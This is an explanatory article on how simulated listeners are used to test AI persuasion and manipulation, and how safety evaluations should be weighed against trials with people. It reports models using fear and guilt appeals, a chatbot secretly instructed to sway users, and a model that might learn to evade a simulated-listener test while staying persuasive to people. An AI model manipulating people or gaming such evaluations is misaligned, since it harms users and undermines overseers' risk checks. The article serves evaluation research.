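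Small models followed the rules poorly, so the team trained three of them with a reward for matching the equations. On 150 cases with parameter values not used in training, the average error in belief fell by 26.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 24 percentage points to 18. This error is the distance from the equations' answer, not from a person's belief. A few lines of code could compute that answer exactly once someone had rated the evidence, but the language model is useful because it can read evidence that nobody has rated.

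Cheng and colleagues also trained small models to be persuaders in the role of the prosecution. GPT-5-mini played the court and followed either Bayes' rule every time or a mixture of rules. When tested on mixed courts, persuaders trained on the mixture moved beliefs 2.5% to 12% further than those trained only on Bayesian courts. Two of the three models also did better on Bayesian courts after mixed training, so they had not simply learned to exploit biases. When the team gave the courts exponents fitted to historical verdicts, mixed training increased the belief change by about 70% for Llama and Qwen but reduced it by 7% for Mistral.

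Those historical verdicts are the study's most direct comparison with human decisions. For each of 446 court sessions, covering 56,623 cases, the researchers found the exponents and conviction threshold that best reproduced the verdicts. For ten sessions, they then gave language models the equation with these values, and compared the results with those from prompts that described the same biases in words. Claude Sonnet 4 matched 80.2% of the verdicts with the equation and 71.1% with the description. Four other models improved by 4.7 to 6.4 percentage points with the equation, while two Llama models did about two points worse.

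The equations had an advantage because their numbers came from verdicts in the same sessions that the models then had to match. The numbers also don't describe one person's reasoning. The researchers treat each session as a single judge, but a session included many cases, and a jury acquitted Gowens. Nobody in the study tried to persuade a living person.

Testing a model on listeners that update their beliefs by different rules can expose a weakness that testing on a single idealized listener would miss. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 tried to get money out of a victim, and in another it tried to get a partner to say a secret word. It posed little risk to Bayesian targets but often succeeded with others, especially those that followed Grether's formula.

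### A network of connected beliefs

Even with biases added, these equations track only one belief. People's beliefs support one another, so someone who comes to think that short videos reduce attention spans may be more likely to agree that social media make people stupid. Moore, Goodman and colleagues built a listener with connected beliefs for PersuasionTrace, their system for tracing beliefs through a conversation.

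GPT-5 argued with human participants, who rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 after every message. The conversations fell into two groups. In 44 conversations, participants moved an average of only 4 points toward GPT-5's side. In another 40, they moved an average of 44 points, mostly early on, then drifted part of the way back. A simulated listener that multiplied its odds by the same factor after every message would never drift back.

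The simulated listener is a Bayesian network, a set of beliefs with a probability for each and links that determine how a change in one affects the others. The researchers built networks for 27 debate topics, with an average of 3.45 supporting beliefs each. Suppose a persuader writes that studies link short videos to poor concentration, and adds that it is heartbreaking to see children bullied online. The listener handles the message in three steps:

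1. A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, splits the message into separate claims. It marks which beliefs each claim bears on, which way it pushes them, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
2. The network raises or lowers the probabilities. The size of each push depends on how relevant the claim is and how susceptible this listener is to that kind of appeal.
3. The language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

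The same fact can count for more or less with this listener depending on how the persuader presents it, so the listener is not a strict Bayesian. Each simulated target responds to just one kind of appeal, whereas most people respond to several. The target that responds to logic, for example, would give weight to the studies and ignore the heartbreak.

The researchers compared the network with a language model that simply played the target and one whose prompt also described the network. The table includes the corresponding human figures where they exist.

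| Target | Human-likeness (0 to 100) | Replay error (0 to 1) | Bias toward one side of an issue | Rank of mere repetition among six persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief network | 81.3 | 0.1429 | 0.077 | 6th |
| Language model | 64.7 | 0.1454 | 0.154 | 2nd |
| Language model told about the network | 64.2 | 0.1450 | 0.236 | 1st |
| People | 80.0 | 0.1507 | Not measured | Not measured |

GPT-5.4 scored human-likeness after reading 50 conversations of each kind and the belief ratings. The network's score did not differ significantly from people's. Describing the network in a prompt did not help, so the advantage probably comes from updating the beliefs in a separate step. But no person judged whether the targets seemed human, and a language model's idea of human behaviour is part of what such a study needs to test.

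Replay error measures how far a simulated target's final beliefs are from those of a real person who started with similar beliefs. Moore and colleagues calculated it on one topic, for which 76 people had also reported their supporting beliefs before and after the conversation. The network came closest, but its error was only a quarter of a percentage point lower than the ordinary language model's, and they treat this as a pilot result.

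All three simulated targets also predicted people better than another person did, but this is easy to achieve. Suppose a third of people end at 20% belief, a third at 40% and a third at 60%. A person drawn at random will miss another's belief by 18 points on average, while a program that always answers 40% will miss by only 13. A simulated listener can therefore get a lower average error by varying less than people do.

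The measure of bias is how differently a target responds to arguments for and against the same claim. One language model that started out 1% in favour of letting felons vote rose to 93% after hearing arguments for it. When it started at 99% and heard arguments against, it stayed at 99%. The network had less of this asymmetry, but we can't tell whether that makes it more like a person. People may also be easier to move in one direction than the other, and we don't have a figure for them.

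The last column comes from the test mentioned earlier, in which one persuader only repeated that the claim was true or false. The other five persuaders were GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. On one topic, repetition shifted an LLM-played target's belief by 89 points, whereas GPT-5's arguments had shifted it by less than one. Moore and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the simulator is bad.

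However, nobody ranked the six persuaders using human listeners, so the correct order is unknown. The network may also have put repetition last largely because of its design. It weights each claim by its use of logic, emotion and authority, and a bare assertion has hardly any of these. Putting repetition last is plausible, but it doesn't show whether the network has the other five in the right order. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, was much less persuasive with the network than with the two LLM-played targets.

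### A language model in the person's role

Networks take work to build for each topic, and Moore and colleagues doubt this is practical at scale. Prompting a language model to play the target takes only a few sentences, but *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) points out that tests in which language models play both sides assume the models represent human thinking adequately, which many researchers dispute.

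One reason to doubt that language models can stand in for human listeners is that they predict people will choose more rationally than they do. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) used 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles, such as a sure $5 or a 50% chance of $7. People's choices correlated at 0.48 with the rule of taking the higher average payoff, while GPT-4o's predictions of those choices, made after reasoning step by step, correlated at 0.94. Results were similar when models made the choices themselves, as if they were participants.

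Reasoning still raised the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's real choices from 0.48 to 0.61. A simulated person can therefore become more accurate even as it becomes too rational, if its earlier errors were unlike people's.

Liu and colleagues also had language models infer what someone wanted from their choices. The models again assumed that the person was rational. People assume this about one another too, and their inferences closely matched the models'. If GPT-5.4 makes the same assumption when it scores human-likeness in PersuasionTrace, it may give high marks to a target whose beliefs change in a reasonable way, whether or not people's beliefs change that way. Human judges might make the same mistake, so using them instead would not fully solve the problem.

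Tests on later models suggest that this tendency persists as models become more capable. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering are more rational than those that don't, though they still differ from people in other ways, such as avoiding unknown odds almost completely. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from psychological decision tasks. Since a target in a persuasion test mainly has to update beliefs, a more advanced model could behave more like an idealized listener than like a person.

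In conversation, though, targets played by LLMs are often persuaded too easily. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) tested messages meant to encourage environmentally friendly behaviour on 1,129 people, on simulated copies of the same people, and on 1,200 invented personas. On a 100-point scale, after adjustment for starting beliefs, the copies ended up 7.5 points more convinced of climate change than the people, and the invented personas 11.1 points more. When the chatbot did not personalise its messages, support for climate policies rose by about 1 point among people, 5 among the copies and 10 among the invented personas. Basing a simulated target on a real person reduced the exaggeration but did not remove it.

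Doudkin and colleagues also compared four persuasive strategies, one of which was to let the chatbot choose its own approach. Across the strategies, the final scores of people and personas had correlations of about −0.9, which suggests that the strategies ranked in nearly opposite orders for the two groups. With only four strategies, this could easily be chance. None of the other three clearly outperformed letting the chatbot choose, so the strategies may not have differed in effectiveness at all.

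LLMs playing people also cooperate readily when nobody is trying to persuade them. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 language models acted as customers in 165 tasks with the same AI agent. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and wrote far fewer short messages. The simulated customers also tended to give all the relevant details at once. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. MindGames' rational bot is less forthcoming than people, but many LLM-played targets are more forthcoming, which would make them unrealistically easy to persuade.

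More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a prompt describing the differences they had found. The prompt made some features more human but lowered the model's overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The best of the 31 models scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

Some LLMs are harder to persuade than others when they play the listener. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, took 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their view. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's view and the other had not. Eight language models played the original poster and judged each reply. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 about a third, when the correct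 figure was half. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the posters ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, with GPT-5.5 scoring highest.

Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, since the models knew the posters only from what they had written. Another person might also struggle to guess which reply had worked. But that doesn't explain why the models responded to different features of the replies. People were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave too much weight to appeals to credibility. The wording of the task mattered even more. When Chen and colleagues asked Gemini to predict the poster's reaction instead of playing the poster, the share of replies it accepted fell from about 80% to 20%.

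Han, Du and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Ψ-Bench*, a benchmark for personalised persuasion. Five people described themselves and then debated a persuader in 50 conversations. The researchers gave the descriptions to a language model, which debated the same persuader in the people's place. The average persuasive effect was 4.94 out of 9 with people and 4.77 with their simulated versions, and the scores for individual conversations had a rank correlation of 0.45.

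Han and colleagues conclude that the simulated targets are a valid proxy for people, but the evidence is thin. Five people can't represent users in general, and a language model scored how far both they and the simulated targets were persuaded by reading the conversations. The model had been good at telling successful from unsuccessful persuasion in real Reddit discussions, so its scores probably reflect what people wrote, but they may not reflect what people believed afterwards, especially if some participants were polite about arguments that hadn't convinced them. Doudkin and colleagues' finding of exaggerated effects deserves more weight, because their study is much larger and asked people about their own views.

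### What each remedy improves

Idealized listeners often get the direction of an effect right already, so direction needs the least improvement. Language models playing people usually get it right too. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that when the models forecast demand, they overreact to new data in stable conditions and underreact in unstable ones, as people do. None of the studies of these remedies shows a remedy correcting a direction that an idealized listener got wrong.

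Biased equations are the most promising way to match the *size* of people's belief changes, because a builder can measure how far people move and adjust the parameters to fit. The Old Bailey prompts give some support for this, though for verdicts rather than beliefs. However, one set of parameters won't be enough. In PersuasionTrace, the average movement across the two groups of people was 23 points, which describes neither group well. A realistic simulation would need some listeners who hardly move and others who move a lot.

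An added bias also has to move the simulated listener closer to how people behave. When Moore, Cooper and colleagues replayed MindGames, the rational bot was already much harder to persuade than people were. Under-inference is a well-documented human bias, but adding it to the bot would have made the predictions worse. An LLM playing the target might correct the bot's error, since it can respond to invented details and confident prose, but it could easily become more persuadable than people are.

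No study has yet shown that a remedy improves the ranking of persuaders. The belief network changes the ranking, but that is an improvement only if the new ranking better matches how well the persuaders work on people. Han and colleagues used a single persuader in their comparison with people, so they had no ranking to check. The most encouraging result is still Wang and Hu's, in which Qwen 72B ranked fifteen combinations of subject and wording almost as people did, but those were versions of one task rather than competing AI systems. Researchers could start with a small trial of whether GPT-5.4 persuades people better than mere repetition does. If it clearly did, that would count against any simulated target that repetition persuades more than GPT-5.4 does.

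Playing a person is the weakest remedy on *mechanism*, because a language model can make a human-like choice for a different reason than a person would. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) had twelve models choose between standard and premium products. Like people, the models chose the premium product more often when the prompt suggested a treat than when it suggested a routine purchase. The paper tested the theory that people do this because thinking of a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. In the ten models where this could be checked, both changes appeared in only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably produce the human pattern.

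Biased equations and belief networks have the advantage of explicit mechanisms, which an experiment can show to be wrong. For example, the social media network predicts how much someone's view of the main claim should change if they stop believing that short videos harm attention. Researchers could give people evidence only about attention and see whether their view of the main claim changes by that amount.

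## What can a safety evaluation conclude from a simulated listener?

A developer that tests a model on simulated listeners before release has to decide how much weight to give the result, and published practice differs. Google relies mainly on trials with people, while Anthropic has set aside an alarming score partly because the test's targets were simulated.

### What developers measure, and on whom

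Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), also uses alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment.

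Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes two tests of manipulation. In one, a chatbot played a user with a decision to make, and Google counted how often Gemini used manipulative tactics. In the other, 610 people in Britain either talked with a model that was told to persuade them or read flashcards with common arguments. Google measured how much their beliefs changed and whether they would donate to a cause or sign a petition. Google relies mainly on the human study to judge whether a model is near the critical level, because the simulated conversations show how often a model tries to manipulate but not whether it succeeds.

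Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the human study found no significant difference in the two models' effects, and Google concluded that the new model was below the critical level. But the human study could have missed a moderate difference. Even if all 421 people in the persuasion condition had talked with each model, the study would have reliably detected only differences of about 10 percentage points or more, assuming a success rate near 40%.

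Anthropic tested how well a "helpful-only" version of its model Mythos 5.1, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, could run an influence campaign. The score was in the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test appears saturated, meaning that it is too easy to distinguish between strong models' abilities.

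That caution is reasonable, but if simulated targets make an alarming score inconclusive, they make a reassuring score inconclusive too. Under the rule in Google's report, the company adds safeguards if it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes harmful manipulation among the capabilities it assesses, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

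Akbulut and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act and its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice define harmful manipulation mainly by the harm it causes. Article 5 of the Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A simulated listener can't be harmed, so a developer who cites results from one also needs evidence that people would respond in a similar way. Akbulut and colleagues argue that developers should also count manipulative tactics, because it wrongs a person to try to bypass their reasoning, even if the attempt fails.

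### One threshold, two errors

Suppose a developer decides that a model needs more safeguards if it wins at least 20% of its MindGames conversations. In Moore and colleagues' hidden condition, o3 won 6% of conversations with the rational bot, 51% with people who played assigned values, and 43% with people who used their own. The developer would therefore decide that o3 needs more safeguards if it tested the model on people, but not if it tested only on the bot.

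Chance is unlikely to explain why the two results fall so far on either side of the threshold. If we treat the games as independent, the uncertainty ranges are about 4% to 10% for the bot and 26% to 63% for the smaller human experiment. Human persuaders won 29% of their hidden games against the bot, so the test would have flagged ordinary people recruited online while clearing o3.

Lowering the bot's threshold would not solve the problem. The developer would have to set it at 6% or below to catch o3, but a persuader can win 7.5% of the time by disclosing facts at random, so the test would also flag persuaders with no skill. The bot can't respond to whatever made o3 persuasive to people, so its choices can't measure that at any threshold.

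The human threshold also needs a baseline, because people who ignored the persuader and guessed would still exceed the threshold. A better threshold would be an increase over the results of a group that chose twice without hearing from a persuader. Without such a group, the human results are good evidence that the bot's pass is unreliable, but they don't show how far o3 would exceed this better threshold.

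Simulated targets can also suggest risks that tests on people would not confirm. In their studies of public policy, Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro to promote one side of an issue, with or without instructions to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt. They also ran both conditions with language models playing the participants.

| Instructions to Gemini 3 Pro | Replies with a manipulative tactic: simulated users | Replies with a manipulative tactic: people |
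|---|---|---|
| Promote one side using manipulative tactics | 64.5% | 30.3% |
| Promote one side | 22.3% | 8.8% |

If the developer's limit were 20% of replies, the model that was only told to promote one side would fail with simulated users and pass with people. Explicit instructions to manipulate raised the rate with both simulated users and people, so the simulation was right about the direction of that effect.

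Akbulut and colleagues think the rates differed because simulated participants converse differently from real ones. For example, two of the four simulated personas had instructions to resist the model's suggestions, which may have led it to apply more pressure. They also note that they could prompt the model more adversarially when no real person would read its replies, so the prompts may have differed as well as the participants.

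The same error can occur when a test measures effects instead of tactics. Doudkin and colleagues ran two simulations of how non-personalised climate messages affect support for climate policies. Either one would have alarmed a developer who had set a 3-point limit on changes of opinion, but the messages moved real people's support by only about 1 point.

### Choosing and training models on a simulated listener

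A simulated listener is more misleading when developers use it to choose between models, because they will tend to pick one whose persuasiveness it underestimates. Suppose ten versions of a model all persuade people 40% of the time. The listener reacts to quirks in each version that people would ignore, so its scores vary around 40% with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the lowest of the ten scores will be about 32%. A developer who releases that version will wrongly believe it is about 8 points less persuasive than the average version. Running the simulation again won't expose the mistake, because the listener will react to the same quirks.

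If the versions differ in true persuasiveness, choosing the one with the lowest score helps somewhat. If their true persuasiveness also has a standard deviation of 5 points, the lowest score will be about 11 points below average, but only half of that reduction will carry over to people.

Training a model against the listener is riskier still, because it tries far more variations than a developer choosing among ten versions and can produce quirks that no version had before. Suppose a developer penalised o3 whenever it persuaded the rational bot. o3 could avoid the penalty by withholding the facts the bot recognises while still using the invented details and confident prose that the bot ignores. Its score would fall to zero, but it might remain just as persuasive to people. Something similar could happen with Abdulhai and colleagues' training against belief misalignment.

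Developers can reduce this risk by keeping one listener out of training, preferably one that updates its beliefs by a different rule. If the model improves only against the training listener, it has probably learned to exploit that listener. Improvement against both is more encouraging, though the two listeners could have the same flaw. The rational bot and the naive chatbot user, for example, both ignore tone. A final test on people who weren't involved in training would catch errors that the listeners share.

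### What trials with people have found

Akbulut and colleagues' nine studies are the best evidence that evaluators should measure manipulative behaviour and its effects separately. In the policy studies, the share of Gemini 3 Pro's replies containing manipulative tactics more than tripled when the model was told to manipulate people. The model changed more minds than a set of information cards did, both with and without that instruction, but the instruction made no significant difference to how many minds it changed.

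People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it maligned some group or cast doubt on people's sources of information. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear and guilt because people were already resisting. A language model also counted the tactics, and its counts are uncertain. On a small set of difficult examples, its agreement with experts was only 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the experts and untrained human raters was slightly worse than chance.

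The effects varied by subject. Compared with people who read the cards, those who talked with the manipulative model had 3.4 times the odds of reversing their position in the finance studies, 2.1 times in the policy studies and 1.4 times in the health studies. Results also differed significantly between countries in 22 of 24 comparisons of participants in India with those in Britain or the United States. A simulated listener that matches British voters discussing a policy may therefore not match Indian investors, and evaluators would need to check it again for each use.

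*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI models with skilled persuaders in 18,978 conversations. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate experiment, people donated about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus when AI tried to persuade them than when the canvassers did.

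The study also allows a rough test of a listener that adds up evidence. The constrained AI had to write at human speed and length. It made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its average effect was about 10 points instead of 14. Suppose a listener starts at 50%, treats all claims as equally strong, and reaches 64% after 37 of them. By Bayes' rule, 12 claims would take her to only 55%, a change of 5 points, whereas people moved by about 10. Perhaps the AI made its best points first, or people paid less attention to each new claim.

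Such a listener would also be a poor guide to how long persuasion lasts. Among the people who could be surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. An idealized listener forgets nothing, so it would stay 12.9 points away from its original view unless it met opposing evidence.

However, people resembled a naive listener in one respect. Whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated (correlation 0.05) to the share of inaccurate claims they had heard. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

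All these participants had agreed to a conversation about a set topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

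Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about payments of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion changed responses by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The open conversation resembles an ordinary persuasion experiment, so even a test on people can indicate a danger that would not appear in everyday use.

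A listener that adds up evidence would have predicted a larger effect from the covert conversations. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that mentioned basic income totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. If every word counted equally, each covert conversation should have had about a quarter of the open conversation's effect, or 0.09 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues divided participants into thirds by how many openings for the topic their earlier conversations had offered, then counted each third's later persuasive conversations.

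| Participants | Persuasive conversations each | Predicted effect if evidence adds up |
|---|---|---|
| Third with the fewest openings | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Third with the most openings | 1.87 | 0.17 |

The measured effect across all participants was half the smaller prediction, and people with more openings did not move further than the rest. The simulated listener correctly predicts the direction of the effect but overestimates its size, and it wrongly predicts that the effect will grow with repetition.

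Forgetting may be part of the reason. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the last seven days. Velez and colleagues warn against treating these figures as causal, because the groups depended on what people chose to talk about. A passing remark may also be weaker evidence per word than a sustained argument.

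The other reason is that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, so rarity explains only part of the gap.

A test that starts with a persuasive conversation, whether the target is a program or a person, measures only the effect of that conversation. To estimate the effect on a population, an evaluator also needs to know how often such conversations occur. Velez and colleagues predicted this without simulating anyone's beliefs. They gave the chatbot its secret instructions and people's earlier conversations, then counted how often it would have argued its case. People in the top third by this measure later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those in the bottom third.

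An average over thousands of people can hide severe harm to a few, so the covert chatbot's small average effect is no evidence that chatbots are safe for someone in a delusional spiral, like Eugene Torres.

### How to validate a simulated listener

An evaluator can check a simulated listener against a modest amount of human data. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Decide in advance what the listener is supposed to predict. It might be the direction of an effect, its size, the ranking of several models, or which side of a threshold a model falls on.
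2. Run the same task on a small sample of people, with the same persuaders, instructions and time limits. Include a group that receives no persuasion, and report the results with and without any exclusions.
3. Replay the human transcripts to the listener. If it makes different choices from the people who had those conversations, its rule for responding to messages is wrong. If it makes the same choices but its live results differ from theirs, the persuader is probably behaving differently with the listener than with people.
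4. Repeat the test with several listeners, such as a naive one, an informed one, one that under-infers and one played by a language model. If the human result is outside their range, none of them is adequate.
5. Check the ranking with persuaders that differ widely in skill, including one that should fail, such as a persuader that only repeats its claim.
6. Check again when a new model arrives, because it may persuade in ways the listener has not met before.

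Some of the human data needed to check a simulated listener's ranking of models already exist. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) measured how persuasive seven models from four companies were in experiments with 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least. An evaluator could run the same models on the same issues against a simulated listener and see whether it reproduces that order.

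How many people the second step needs depends on how large an error the evaluator wants to detect. To compare two success rates, p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄, the standard formula for the number of games on each side is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no difference.

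| True success rates | Games needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 6% and 40% | 23 |
| 20% and 25% | About 1,100 |

An error as large as the bot's error about o3 therefore takes few games to discover. Moore and colleagues would probably have found it with 23 games against the bot and 23 against people.

A small trial can reveal large errors in a simulator but can't establish that it is accurate. If people and the simulated listener each choose the persuader's proposal in about 40% of 23 games, the uncertainty about the difference between them is still about 28 percentage points in either direction. Showing that a listener is accurate to within a few points, or ranking two persuaders with similar success rates, requires a sample closer to the one in the second row of the table.

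Simulated games need no human participants, so an evaluator can run many more of them than human games. If they put the simulated listener's success rate at almost exactly 20%, detecting a human rate of 25% takes about 530 human games instead of 1,100. This saving applies only when comparing a simulation with people. Ranking two persuaders by their effect on people still requires the full human sample for each.

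The formula understates the number of games needed because it treats games as independent, when games played by the same person tend to resemble one another. If each person plays five games and the correlation between them is 0.2, the evaluator needs 1.8 times as many games. The evaluator also needs extra games to make up for exclusions. An evaluator who excluded as large a share of games as Moore and colleagues did in their role-play experiment would have to run 52 human games to end up with 23.

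### Reasons to keep idealized listeners

Even if people are the standard, an idealized listener is useful partly because it can isolate a specific ability. o3's success with people shows that it is persuasive, but it could have succeeded in many ways. Its failure with the strict rational bot points more specifically to a weakness in finding out what a listener knows and wants or in using the answers.

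This kind of diagnosis could give early warning. A model that learns to question the bot and withhold unhelpful facts has gained an ability to tailor its persuasion to an individual, even if its success rate with people stays the same. The bot doesn't have to resemble a person for this purpose, as long as the evaluator reports the result as an ability, not as a level of risk.

Simulated listeners are also useful for screening models between human trials. Google's framework calls for checks on successive versions of a model during development, and allows lighter versions of its main tests to confirm that a model remains below a critical level. No company could run a trial with hundreds of people for every version, but it could run one on an early version, test that version on an idealized listener, and then repeat only the simulation as training continues. A sudden jump in the simulated score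 would be a reason to run a new human trial.

A flat score would be weaker evidence, because a new version could become more persuasive in ways a rational listener can't detect, such as by using warmer or more confident prose. The company should therefore repeat the human trial from time to time even when the simulated scores are stable, and whenever it changes something the listener ignores.

Some harms, such as the delusional spirals that Chandra and colleagues simulated, are too serious to test on people. Akbulut and colleagues likewise used simulated participants to test prompts that would have been too adversarial for their human studies.

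Researchers can't validate these simulations directly, but they can test parts of them. Batista and Griffiths used a number puzzle to test whether agreeable evidence makes people more confident, and Mehta and colleagues' chat logs allowed a check on the feedback loop between user and chatbot. If both parts hold, a simulated spiral is a good reason to add safeguards and monitor real conversations for signs of one, though it doesn't show how often users are harmed. The absence of a spiral in the simulation doesn't show that a chatbot is safe for vulnerable users, because the simulation leaves out attachment and illness.
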